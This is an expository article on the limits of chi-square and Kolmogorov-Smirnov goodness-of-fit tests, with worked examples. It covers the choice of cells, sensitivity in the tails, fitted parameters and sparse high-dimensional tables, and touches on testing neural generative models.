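# Why chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests break down for high-dimensional data and neural generative models

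## What do the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests check?

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a stated probability distribution. The two classical examples are the chi-square test, which Karl Pearson published in 1900, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed in the 1930s. The chi-square test uses counts in categories, such as the faces of a die, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses continuous measurements, such as waiting times. Scientists have long relied on both for data in which each observation is a single number or category. Physicists and machine-learning researchers now need to test goodness of fit for images, text and records of particle collisions, where one observation may consist of thousands of numbers, and for neural networks that generate such data. Both tests break down in these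 settings for several reasons.

### The vocabulary of testing

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data provide strong evidence against it. In a goodness-of-fit test, the null hypothesis is that the sample came from a stated distribution. For example, it might be that a die is fair, or that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. These are point nulls, because each specifies one exact distribution. The claim that waiting times follow some exponential distribution, with no stated mean, is a composite null, because it specifies only a family of distributions.

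The tester next computes a single number from the data, the test statistic, which grows as the data depart from the null hypothesis. The p-value expresses how large the statistic is relative to the values expected when the null hypothesis is true. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines it informally as the probability, under a specified model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a cut-off called the significance level, conventionally 0.05. The value of the statistic at that cut-off is the critical value.

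The American Statistical Association issued its statement on p-values partly to correct two common misreadings. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis. Wasserstein and Lazar explain that "many other hypotheses may be equally or more consistent with the observed data." A sample may pass a test only because the test was weak.

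A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the significance level caps its probability. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when the stated distribution is wrong, so higher power means fewer type II errors. Power depends on the sample size and on the distribution the data actually came from. A test is consistent if its power against any fixed distribution other than the stated one tends to 1 as the sample grows.

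If the tester can name the rival distribution in advance, a test aimed at that rival will have the most power against it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares the probabilities they give to the data. When the tester can't name a rival, which is often the case, the alternative is an omnibus test, which is meant to catch any kind of departure from the hypothesized distribution. It has less power against each particular departure than a test aimed at that departure.

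Goodness-of-fit tests are also known as one-sample tests, because they compare one sample with a known distribution. A two-sample test checks whether two unknown distributions match, using a sample from each. *Homogeneity testing* is an older name for two-sample testing, and *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (2026) gives a newer name from machine learning, out-of-distribution detection.

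### Pearson's statistic

Pearson's test needs data sorted into cells, which may be natural categories or regions into which the tester has cut a continuous range. For each cell the tester takes the observed count O and the expected count E, which is the sample size n times the probability that the null hypothesis gives to the cell. The statistic is the sum over all k cells:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Wolfgang Rolke, a statistician at the University of Puerto Rico, gives an example in his lecture slides of a die rolled 1,000 times. It lands on one 187 times, two 168 times, three 161 times, four 147 times, five 176 times and six 161 times. A fair die should give about 166.7 of each. There are 20.3 more ones than expected, which adds 20.3²/166.7, or 2.48, to the chi-square statistic. There are 19.7 fewer fours than expected, which adds 2.32. The other four faces together add less than 1, and the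 total is 5.72.

Dividing by E puts all the cells on a common scale. Over repeated samples of size n, the count in a cell with probability p has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so (O − E)²/E averages 1 − p. Because the probabilities sum to 1, these averages add up to k − 1 over the k cells. A fair die therefore gives a statistic of 5 on average, regardless of the number of rolls, and 5.72 is unremarkable.

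The number k − 1 is also the test's degrees of freedom, a term that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922. The observed counts must add up to n, so any five of the six deviations determine the sixth. Pearson derived the statistic's whole distribution as well as its average. In large samples the distribution approaches a curve that depends only on the number of cells, not on their probabilities, so one printed table could serve every problem. With 5 degrees of freedom, a statistic of 5.72 has a p-value of about 0.33, so a fair die would produce a value at least that large about one time in three. The critical value at the 5 percent level is 11.07. Rolke also estimated this threshold by simulating 10,000 experiments with a fair die and finding the value that the largest 5 percent of the statistics exceeded. He got 10.95, so Pearson's approximation is close with 1,000 rolls.

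In Pearson's own example, the data fit the hypothesis of fair dice poorly. Pearson (1900), *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, uses the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon's record of how many dice showed a five or a six in each of 26,306 throws of twelve dice. The 13 possible counts, from zero to twelve, are the cells. The statistic was 43.87, with a p-value of 0.000016, or odds of 62,499 to 1 against so poor a match by chance. Fives and sixes came up slightly too often. No single throw could have shown this, but the sample was large enough for the test to detect it.

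A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and it grows with the sample size. Suppose one face of the die is a quarter likelier than each of the others, so that it comes up 20 percent of the time instead of 16.7 percent. The chi-square test has power of about 0.56 against this die with 1,000 rolls and nearly 0.9 with 2,000, and its power approaches 1 as the rolls increase. The drawback, as Wasserstein and Lazar point out, is that with enough data even a trivial effect can produce a small p-value.

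For continuous data, the tester must first cut the range into cells, and the chi-square test then checks only the probabilities of those cells. Suppose the null hypothesis is that observations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tester cuts the range at one half. A distribution that puts half of its observations close to 0.25 and the other half close to 0.75 is far from even, but it gives each cell exactly the right probability, so more data will not raise the test's power against it. The chi-square test with fixed cells is therefore not consistent for continuous data. Finer cells let the test detect more of these differences, but Pearson expected the number of groups seldom to exceed 30 and warned that with "a very great number of groups" the test "becomes illusory."

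### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the distribution function F instead of cells. For each value x, F(x) is the probability that an observation is at or below x. F rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and it determines the distribution completely. The empirical distribution function Fₙ(x) is the fraction of the n observations in the sample that are at or below x. Its graph is a staircase that goes up by 1/n at each observation. As the sample grows, the largest gap between Fₙ and the true distribution function shrinks to 0, a result known as the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem.

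If F₀ is the distribution function under the null hypothesis, the statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two graphs:

D = max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F₀(x)|

There is no need to search every x. The staircase is flat between observations and F₀ never falls, so the widest gap must occur just before or just after a step. The tester sorts the observations and checks two gaps at each, a shortcut that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Statistics for Applications* (2016) gives as the practical formula. Here is the calculation for five observations under the null hypothesis of an even spread between 0 and 1, for which F₀(x) is simply x:

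| Observation, in order | F₀ | Staircase before the step | Staircase after the step | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The statistic is 0.39. Massey (1951), *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, gives a critical value of 0.565 for five observations at the 5 percent level, so the tester does not reject the null hypothesis. Four of the five points lie in the lower half of the range, but with so few observations the test can detect only a large mismatch.

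Massey's table has a single column for the 5 percent level, with no separate versions for normal, exponential or uniform distributions, because the test is distribution-free. This means that its critical values are the same whatever continuous distribution the null hypothesis specifies. For example, if the five observations had been waiting times of 0.105, 0.248, 0.431, 0.528 and 1.139 minutes, and the null hypothesis an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, then F₀(x) = 1 − e^(−x) would give 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.68. Only the first column of the example's table would change, and D would again be 0.39.

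MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 28* gives the general proof, which takes the same approach. The proof assumes that the null hypothesis is true and that F₀ is continuous, then replaces each observation X with U = F₀(X), a step called the probability integral transform. For any t between 0 and 1, U is at or below t when X is at or below the point where F₀ reaches t. By the definition of a distribution function, this happens with probability t, so U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever F₀ was. Because F₀ never decreases, the transform also keeps the observations in order, so the staircase has the same heights as before and each gap keeps its size. Every continuous null hypothesis therefore reduces to the same problem about evenly spread numbers, which mathematicians had to solve only once.

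The argument works only if the distribution is continuous, since a jump in F₀ would leave gaps in the values U can take. The observations must also lie on a line, where "at or below" puts them all in a single order.

In large samples √n·D also has a known limiting distribution, the one that Kolmogorov derived:

P(√n·D ≤ t) → 1 − 2 Σ (−1)^(i−1) e^(−2i²t²), summing over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 gives t = 1.36, so the critical value is 1.36/√n, or 0.136 for 100 observations. The critical value shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. If the true distribution function differs from F₀, D settles near the largest difference between them, and the critical value eventually drops below D. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is therefore consistent against every distribution other than F₀, including the two-cluster example that the two-cell chi-square test cannot detect. By Massey's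 large-sample bound, 47 observations are enough for power of at least one half against any distribution function whose largest difference from F₀ is 0.2.

He also compared the power of the two tests with 1,000 observations at the 5 percent level. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was guaranteed power of at least one half once the largest gap between the true and stated distribution functions reached 0.043, while the chi-square test required a gap of 0.083. This comparison favors the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because it measures distance by the same gap that the test's statistic is based on. Still, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is an attractive omnibus test for a single continuous variable, because there are no cells to choose and one table of critical values covers all problems.

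### Neural generative models

A neural generative model is a neural network trained on examples to produce new data that resembles them. Most kinds turn random noise into an image, a sound or a simulated particle collision. For testing, the main difference among them is whether they can also compute a likelihood, the probability or density that the model assigns to a particular data point. Explicit-likelihood models can, while sampler-only models only produce samples.

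Autoregressive models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, build each data point piece by piece, assigning each piece a probability given those before it. The product of these probabilities is the data point's exact likelihood. Normalizing flows transform noise with a function that has an exact inverse (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026, *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*). Running the function backward on an image recovers the noise that would have produced it. The image's likelihood is the density of that noise, corrected for how much the function stretches or squeezes space at that point.

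Generative adversarial networks are the clearest case of sampler-only models. A generator network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, without anyone calculating a density. Variational autoencoders fall in between. They decode a random code into a data point, and an exact likelihood would require adding up the contributions of all possible codes. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), training uses a lower bound on the likelihood instead. Writers therefore classify these models differently. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) groups them with adversarial networks as "implicit models," whereas *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) accepts them as likelihood models because random sampling can approximate the missing sum.

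Diffusion models learn to turn noise into data by removing the noise gradually, over many steps. In principle they also have a likelihood, which can be computed by tracking how the density changes along the whole path from data to noise. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes the result as typically only approximate, because both the network and the numerical solution contain errors. The computation is also slow. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) reports that one accurate value usually takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network, and proposes a way to train models that need only a few. This matters because, according to Diefenbacher and colleagues, diffusion models and their close relatives now produce the best samples in physics, while flows remain the first choice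 for computing densities.

People want to test such models for two purposes. One is to check a model's samples against real data. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, physicists are trying out generative networks as fast substitutes for detector simulations, which may come to need more computing power than is available. An error in the generated collisions would carry over into the measurements that depend on them. A two-sample test suits this purpose because it compares generated data with real or conventionally simulated data, and it works even if the model can only produce samples.

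The other purpose is to test new data against a model, which serves as the stated distribution. A physicist who has trained a model on known kinds of collision may want to find events of other kinds, and an engineer may want to know whether the images a system now receives resemble those it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, framed this as a goodness-of-fit problem, in which the test must decide whether one or more observations came from the model or from some other distribution. They assumed no knowledge of the other distribution, so the test had to be omnibus.

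They devised a test that uses only the model's likelihoods, intended for data with more than 500 dimensions and models trained on more than 25,000 examples. They discussed the classical tests only briefly, writing that the great majority of goodness-of-fit tests require either the model's distribution function or an empirical one. In many dimensions, these functions give the probability, or the fraction of the sample, at or below a given point in every coordinate at once. A neural generative model has no available formula for its distribution function, and numerical approximations are "hopelessly slow due to the curse of dimensionality," the mathematician Richard Bellman's name for how difficulties multiply as dimensions are added. Empirical distribution functions, they wrote, lose statistical power exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem of too little data rather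 than computing time. Their wording doesn't cover the chi-square test, which requires only the probabilities of cells.

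## Where do the two tests go wrong even on one variable?

The chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests can mislead even when each observation is a single number, because of how they summarize the data and how testers set the critical values.

### The choice of cells

With continuous data, the placement of the cell edges can change the chi-square test's result. The documentation for the statistics software SAS has an example that tests whether 50 plate gaps, measured in centimeters, follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The p-value is 0.2756 with cells 0.2 cm wide and 0.082 with cells 0.3 cm wide, so at a significance level of 0.10 the test rejects the lognormal distribution only with the wider cells. Tests based on the empirical distribution function avoid this problem because they don't use cells.

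The choice of cells also affects the test's power. Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora (2020), in *A Chi-square Goodness-of-Fit Test for Continuous Distributions against a known Alternative*, tested whether samples of 1,000 from t distributions, which are bell-shaped but have heavier tails than the normal distribution, came from a standard normal distribution. With about 11 cells, the power averaged over 20 t distributions was 40 percent for cells of equal width and 18 percent for cells of equal probability under the null hypothesis. This is probably because each outermost equal-probability cell covers 9 percent of the normal distribution, so a few extra observations far out in the tail barely change its count. Yet equal-probability cells are the usual advice, and the US standards agency NIST recommends them as generally the most powerful choice.

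The best number of cells is also hard to choose. One rule of thumb from NIST, 2n^(2/5), gives about 32 cells for 1,000 observations, but Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora got their highest power against the t distributions, 46 percent, with only three. When they tested for a uniform distribution and the true density was a gently sloping line, two cells did better than every larger number they tried, at every sample size from 100 to 2,000. They found good cells with an automatic search, but the tester must name an alternative distribution in advance, so the result is no longer an omnibus test.

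Wherever the edges go, the test misses any change that leaves the cell probabilities alone, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 24* shows why more data do not help. Suppose a cell has probability p under the null hypothesis and q in reality. Its contribution to the chi-square statistic is the square of

(O − np)/√(np) = (O − nq)/√(np) + √n·(q − p)/√p

The first term on the right is random noise whose typical size does not change as n grows. The second term grows without limit, but only if q differs from p. If every cell has the right probability, the statistic has the same distribution as under a true null hypothesis, however large the sample.

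For example, suppose the null hypothesis is an even spread between 0 and 1, the chi-square test uses ten equal cells, and every observation falls in the left half of its cell. Half of the range is empty, but each cell still receives a tenth of the observations on average, so the test rejects 5 percent of the time, just as it would if the null hypothesis were true. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect the difference, but it needs many observations, because the two distribution functions are never more than 0.05 apart and the critical value falls to 0.05 only at about 740 observations.

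If a change moves probability only within cells, the chi-square test can't detect it, and the distribution function shifts by at most the probability of the largest cell. For a given number of cells, this limit is smallest when all cells have equal probability. *Modern Developments in Chi-square Goodness-of-Fit Testing* (Hutchinson, 1983) lists this among the advantages of equal-probability cells.

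The chi-square statistic also discards the position and sign of each deviation. *Estimation of Goodness-of-Fit in Multidimensional Analysis Using Distance to Nearest Neighbor* (Narsky, 2018) illustrates this with three fits of a bell-shaped signal on a flat background, each with 20 cells. In the first, every cell is off by a similar amount. In the second, the whole misfit is in a single cell at the left edge, and in the third, it is in the two central cells, where the signal is. All three have a chi-square of 19.34 with 20 degrees of freedom, and so a p-value of about 0.5. But a physicist would treat them differently, and would suspect from the central misfit that the signal model was wrong.

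The chi-square test needs no order among its cells and no distance between them, so it works for blood types or words as well as for numbers, and for any space that a tester can cut into regions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs ordered values. It can handle discrete numbers, but the scientific computing textbook *Numerical Recipes* notes in its chapter *Statistical Description of Data* (2007) that the standard critical values are then conservative. This means that the test rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the significance level allows.

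### Weakness in the tails

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the same critical value for the gap between the empirical and stated distribution functions at every point x. Under the null hypothesis, however, that gap has variance F₀(x)(1 − F₀(x))/n, which is largest at the median, where F₀ is one half, and shrinks toward zero in the tails. A critical value high enough to allow for chance gaps near the median is therefore far too high for the tails.

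With 1,000 observations, the critical value at the 5 percent level is 0.043. The table compares two gaps of 0.03, one in the lower tail and one at the median:

| | 1st percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Observations expected at or below this point | 10 | 500 |
| Observations found | 40 | 530 |
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Anderson-Darling weight | 101 | 4 |
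| Berk-Jones value | 25.9 | 1.8 |

Neither gap is large enough to reject the null hypothesis. That is reasonable for the gap at the median, but four times the expected number of extreme observations is overwhelming evidence against the stated distribution.

In 1952 Theodore Anderson and Donald Darling proposed dividing the squared gap by its variance, apart from the factor n, and averaging over the whole distribution:

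A² = n ∫ (Fₙ − F₀)² / [F₀(1 − F₀)] dF₀

The Anderson-Darling test gives a gap at the 1st percentile about 25 times as much weight as an equal gap at the median. It is distribution-free, like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and its critical value at the 5 percent level is about 2.5.

Robert Berk and Douglas Jones took another approach in 1979. Under the null hypothesis, the number of observations at or below x behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability F₀(x). Their test compares how well two coins explain that number, one with probability F₀(x) and one with the observed fraction Fₙ(x). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

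n·[Fₙ ln(Fₙ/F₀) + (1 − Fₙ) ln((1 − Fₙ)/(1 − F₀))]

and the test uses its largest value over all x. It is particularly sensitive to deviations in the extreme tails.

In the experiment with t distributions, Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora found average power of 21 percent for Anderson-Darling and 11 percent for Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Anderson-Darling gives more weight to the tails, which did not hurt it when they tested a uniform distribution against linear ones, where its power was 63 percent and Kolmogorov-Smirnov's was 60 percent. The chi-square test with equal-width cells beat both on the t distributions, but no test was best in every experiment.

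### Clusters and notches

Distribution functions add up probability from left to right, so a surplus in one place can cancel a shortage just beside it. Narsky shows this with two samples of four points, tested against an even spread between 0 and 1. Sample A is 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and sample B is 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4. Sample A's distribution function is 1/4 too low just before each point and exactly right just after it. Sample B's jumps by 1/2 at each pair of points, from 1/4 too low to 1/4 too high. The largest gap, which is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is therefore 1/4 for both samples, although only sample A looks evenly spread.

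A chi-square test with two equal cells can't separate them either, since each sample has two points in each half. With four cells, and points on an edge counted to the left, sample A has one point in each and a statistic of 0. Sample B has counts of 2, 0, 2 and 0 and a statistic of 4. (Four observations are too few for the usual critical values to apply.)

Narsky adds that which sample looks more uniform depends on what the tester is looking for. A physicist searching for peaks on a flat background would be suspicious of the pairs in sample B. But some detectors switch off briefly after each event, so when events come fast, the detectors trigger at fixed intervals instead of at random. A physicist checking for that fault would worry about the regular spacing in sample A.

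*Statistical Description of Data* gives a more extreme case, a stated distribution with a narrow "notch" where the probability is zero. Suppose the notch runs from 0.50 to 0.51 and the stated distribution is uniform over the rest of the range from 0 to 1, but the data are actually uniform over the whole range. About one observation in 100 falls in the notch, and the first one disproves the null hypothesis. But the two distribution functions differ by only about 0.005, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov critical value falls that low only when the sample passes 70,000 observations, about 700 of them in the notch. A chi-square test that made the notch a cell would have an expected count of zero there, so one observation would make the statistic infinite.

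### Distributions fitted to the same data

The critical values so far assume a point null chosen without looking at the data. Often the tester has only a composite null, such as the hypothesis that the data are normal with unknown mean and standard deviation. The tester can estimate these parameters from the sample and then test the same sample against the fitted distribution, but fitting pulls the distribution toward the data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is therefore smaller than it would be for a distribution chosen in advance, and the critical values in the standard tables are far too large.

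Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary*, measured the effect with 2,000 simulated samples of 100 observations. With a normal distribution fixed in advance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected the true null hypothesis 5.1 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent. The rate fell to 0.0 percent with a fitted normal distribution and was 0.7 percent with a fitted exponential distribution. A test that rejects this rarely also loses much of its power to detect a wrong model.

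More data do not solve the problem. If θ stands for the true parameters and θ̂ for the estimates, then in large samples

√n(Fₙ − F_θ̂) ≈ √n(Fₙ − F_θ) − (∂F_θ/∂θ)·√n(θ̂ − θ)

The estimation error θ̂ − θ shrinks like 1/√n, so the correction on the right does not shrink relative to the first term as n grows. Both terms come from the same observations, and the correction cancels much of the first term. Fitting a normal distribution reduces the variance of the scaled gap at the median from 0.25 to 0.25 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, according to the variance formula that Cui and colleagues give.

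Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, estimated the right critical values for a normal distribution by simulation. These are their results at the 5 percent level, with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic multiplied by √n and slightly adjusted for sample size:

| Test | Sample size | Parameters known | Parameters fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
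| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 50 | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 5,000 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| Anderson-Darling | 50 | 2.54 | 0.76 |
| Anderson-Darling | 5,000 | 2.51 | 0.76 |

The statistician Hubert Lilliefors published corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov tables for the normal distribution in 1967 and the exponential distribution in 1969. Two tables were needed because the test is no longer distribution-free once parameters are fitted to the data. The normal table works for every mean and standard deviation, and the exponential table works for every rate. For other families such as the gamma distributions, the critical value depends on the unknown true parameters, so no single table covers the whole family.

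The general remedy is to calibrate the test by simulation. The tester fits the model to the data, simulates many samples from the fitted model, and refits the model to each sample before computing its statistic. The refitting is crucial. Capasso and colleagues show that without it, the tester just gets back the critical values for known parameters. With refitting, the error rates that Cui and colleagues measured returned to 4.4 percent for the normal distribution and 5.2 percent for the exponential. When they fitted a lognormal distribution to earthquake accelerations, refitting lowered the p-value from 0.016 to below 0.001. Testers can also avoid this particular bias by fitting a model to one sample and testing it on another, as is common with neural networks.

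The chi-square test has a simpler correction, though it took decades to establish. Fisher showed in the 1920s that each parameter estimated from the cell counts removes one degree of freedom. Pearson had thought estimating parameters would make no practical difference. With ten cells and two fitted parameters, there are 7 degrees of freedom instead of 9, and the 5 percent critical value is 14.07 instead of 16.92. A tester who kept the higher value would reject a true null hypothesis only 1.8 percent of the time.

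But most people estimate parameters from the original observations, not from the cell counts. Chernoff and Lehmann (1954), in *The Use of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in χ² Tests*, proved that the statistic then no longer follows a chi-square distribution, even in large samples. It tends to be larger than Fisher's correction allows for, because the estimates are chosen to fit the individual observations rather than the cell counts. Hutchinson explains that its distribution lies between the chi-square distributions with and without Fisher's correction to the degrees of freedom. In the example with ten cells, a tester who used 14.07 would therefore have a true error rate between 5 and 12 percent. The test now rejects too often, which is the opposite of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error.

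Chernoff and Lehmann judged the error minor for Poisson distributions but possibly serious for normal ones. When Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to 1,000 observations and used ten cells, they found a true error rate of over 9 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Choosing the parameters that minimize the chi-square statistic brought the rate back to 5 percent. Another remedy, the Rao-Robson statistic, adds a term to Pearson's statistic to restore a chi-square distribution with all k − 1 degrees of freedom.

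### Passing with little data

Even with correct critical values, a test that does not reject may have had too little data. For example, the earlier two-cluster distribution has half of its observations close to 0.25 and half close to 0.75, yet a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with five observations usually fails to reject an even spread. The critical value is 0.565, but the statistic is only about 0.55 when four observations land in one cluster and one in the other. The test therefore rejects only when all five land in the same cluster, which happens one time in 16.

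The test's power is about 6 percent. Evenly spread data pass about 95 percent of the time and the clustered data about 94 percent, so a pass is almost no evidence about which distribution is right. The power rises to 34 percent with 10 observations and 82 percent with 20.

Subtler differences take far more data to detect. The chi-square test detects the loaded die about 56 percent of the time in 1,000 rolls, but only about 9 percent of the time in 100 rolls. For any sample size, some differences are too small to find. *Statistical Description of Data* points out that no practical amount of data could distinguish two distributions that differ by one part in ten billion.

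## Why does binning fail as dimensions are added?

The chi-square test works on any data that a tester can sort into cells. For data with many dimensions, the tester creates the cells by cutting each axis into intervals, then counts the observations in each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes, so almost all of them are soon empty.

### Counting the cells

Ten intervals per axis give 10^d cells in d dimensions, or 1,000 cells for three variables, 10 billion for ten and 10^20 for twenty. With fewer intervals per axis, the number of cells still grows exponentially. Each pixel in a 28 by 28 black-and-white image has only two possible values, but the 784 pixels allow 2^784 different images, or about 10^236.

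A common rule of thumb is that the chi-square test needs an expected count of at least five in every cell. If all cells are equally likely, the sample must be at least five times the number of cells. With ten bins per variable, that is 5,000 observations for three variables, 50 billion for ten and 5 × 10^20 for twenty. If some cells are less likely than others, the sample must be larger.

Yates (1934), in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*, already called a minimum expected count of five customary, although statisticians usually credit the rule to William Cochran, who discussed minimum expected counts in *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952). Cochran's own rule was more lenient. His 1954 version, quoted by Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018) in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, allows expected counts as low as one if no more than about a fifth of the cells fall below five.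 Cochran considered the test accurate enough if its true error rate was between 4 and 6 percent when the intended rate was 5 percent. He never explained where the rule came from, but when Kroonenberg and Verbeek calculated exact error rates for 1.3 million small tables, it worked well for all but the smallest table size.

The lenient version hardly helps in many dimensions. If a fifth of the cells have one observation and the rest have five, the average is 4.2 per cell, so ten variables need 42 billion observations instead of 50 billion. In simulations, Agresti and Yang (1987), *An empirical investigation of some effects of sparseness in contingency tables*, found that Pearson's test kept roughly the right error rate down to an average of about one observation per cell. Even that average would require 10 billion observations.

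The usual remedy is to merge cells until each has enough observations. With 60,000 images, the rule of five allows at most 12,000 cells. Since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384, the tester can sort the images by the values of only 13 pixels. The test then ignores the other 771 pixels, unless the tester defines the cells another way.

### What rare cells do to the statistic

The chi-square approximation for Pearson's statistic is based on each cell's count being roughly normally distributed around its expected value. Counts in very rare cells are far from normal. If the expected count is 0.01, the cell is empty 99 percent of the time and adds only 0.01 to the statistic, but when it contains a single observation, it adds (1 − 0.01)²/0.01, or about 98.

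Suppose 10,000 observations fall into nine common cells, each with an expected count of 1,111, and 100 rare cells, each with an expected count of 0.01. The rare cells together receive one observation on average. A chi-square test on these 109 cells has 108 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 133 at the 5 percent level. One observation in the rare cells brings the statistic to about 107, and two bring it to about 205. The test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis whenever two or more observations land in rare cells, which happens 26 percent of the time.

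A large sample does not prevent this error. *Log-Linear Models and Frequency Tables with Small Expected Cell Counts* (Haberman, 1977) gives conditions under which the chi-square approximation still holds when expected counts are small, provided that the sample and the number of cells are both large. But Haberman warned in 1988, as Agresti (1992) summarizes, that the approximation can be very poor, even with quite a large sample, when a table contains both small and large expected counts. Agresti adds that simulation studies have made it "hopeless to expect simple guidelines" on when the approximation is adequate.

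The statistic's exact variance shows why the mixture matters. Samusenko (2011), in *Inconsistency of χ2 test for sparse categorical data*, gives a formula that can be rearranged as

variance = 2(k − 1)(1 − 1/n) + (Σ 1/p − k²)/n

where p is each cell's probability under the null hypothesis. The first part is close to 2(k − 1), the variance of the chi-square distribution. The second part is zero if all cells are equally likely, because Σ 1/p is then exactly k², but a few tiny probabilities can make it enormous. In the example with 109 cells, the first part is 216 and the second is about 10,000.

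Calibration by simulation corrects the error rate but not the loss of power. In the same example, the simulated critical value would be about 300, because three observations in rare cells are not unusual enough to reject the null hypothesis. If the rare cells happen to be empty, a misfit among the nine common cells, which hold 99.99 percent of the data, must raise the statistic to about 300 to be detected. A test of those nine cells alone would have a critical value of 15.5, so noise from the rare cells can hide a misfit that this smaller test would detect.

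This also happens with real data. William Perkins, Mark Tygert and Rachel Ward tested a model against a table of counts from a 1992 genetics paper, using simulation to find the p-values. According to a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Chi-square FAIL when many cells have small expected values*, Pearson's statistic gave a p-value of 0.693, while the sum of (O − E)², without dividing by E, gave 0.039. Only one cell's count was far from the model's prediction, and that cell was among the largest in the table.

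Some readers of the post objected that neither statistic is better in general. Removing the denominators makes the test less sensitive to rare cells, and in genetics the rare variants may have the largest effects. But according to *USP* (2021), Pearson's denominators give the test good power only against departures in low-probability cells. The usual critical values are also least reliable in those cells.

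### When a wrong distribution seems to fit better

With very sparse data, a wrong distribution can even produce a smaller chi-square statistic than the right one. Pearson's formula is equivalent to

χ² = Σ O²/E − n

If hardly any cell contains more than one observation, O² equals O in nearly every cell, and each observation adds 1/E for its cell. The statistic is then higher when more observations land in rare cells, where E is small. Moving probability from rare cells to common ones can therefore lower the statistic.

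Samusenko demonstrates this with 200 observations and 600 cells. Under the null hypothesis, half of the cells share 20 percent of the probability and the other half share 80 percent. Under the true distribution, the rarer half never occurs, so it has no observations where the null hypothesis predicts about 40. Samusenko's formulas give an average statistic of 599 under the null hypothesis, with a standard deviation of 47, but only 424 under the true distribution. The usual test would almost never detect the difference because it rejects only for large values. Samusenko proposes rejecting when the statistic is far from k − 1 in either direction.

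The likelihood-ratio test, the main classical alternative to Pearson's, sums O·ln(O/E) over the cells and doubles the total. *Profile Statistics for Sparse Contingency Tables under Poisson Sampling* (Radavičius and Samusenko, 2011) proved that this test can fail in the same way.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, compared several tests on 400 observations in 1,000 cells. Their null hypothesis was a power law, in which the second most common cell is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. They set every critical value by simulation, so a bad approximation could not affect any test. When they raised the probabilities of the two most common cells and rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1, Pearson's test and the likelihood-ratio test had very low power.

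Under this power law, Pearson's test can reject a false null hypothesis less often than a true one. The null hypothesis gives the most common cell a probability of 0.134, so about 53 of 400 observations should fall in it. Suppose its true probability is 0.25, and the probabilities of the other cells shrink in proportion. It would then receive about 100 observations, almost seven standard deviations more than expected. But the average chi-square statistic would fall from 999 to 912, because fewer observations would land in the rare cells.

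### The truncated statistic

Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, proposed a modified statistic to limit the influence of rare cells:

T = Σ [(O − E)² − O] / max(p, 1/k)

The statistic is called the truncated chi-square because no denominator can fall below 1/k, the average probability of a cell. Dividing by a cell's probability p instead of its expected count E changes only the scale. In the power-law example, the rarest cell has a probability of 0.000134 and the floor is 0.001, so the floor reduces the weight of an observation there by a factor of about 7.5.

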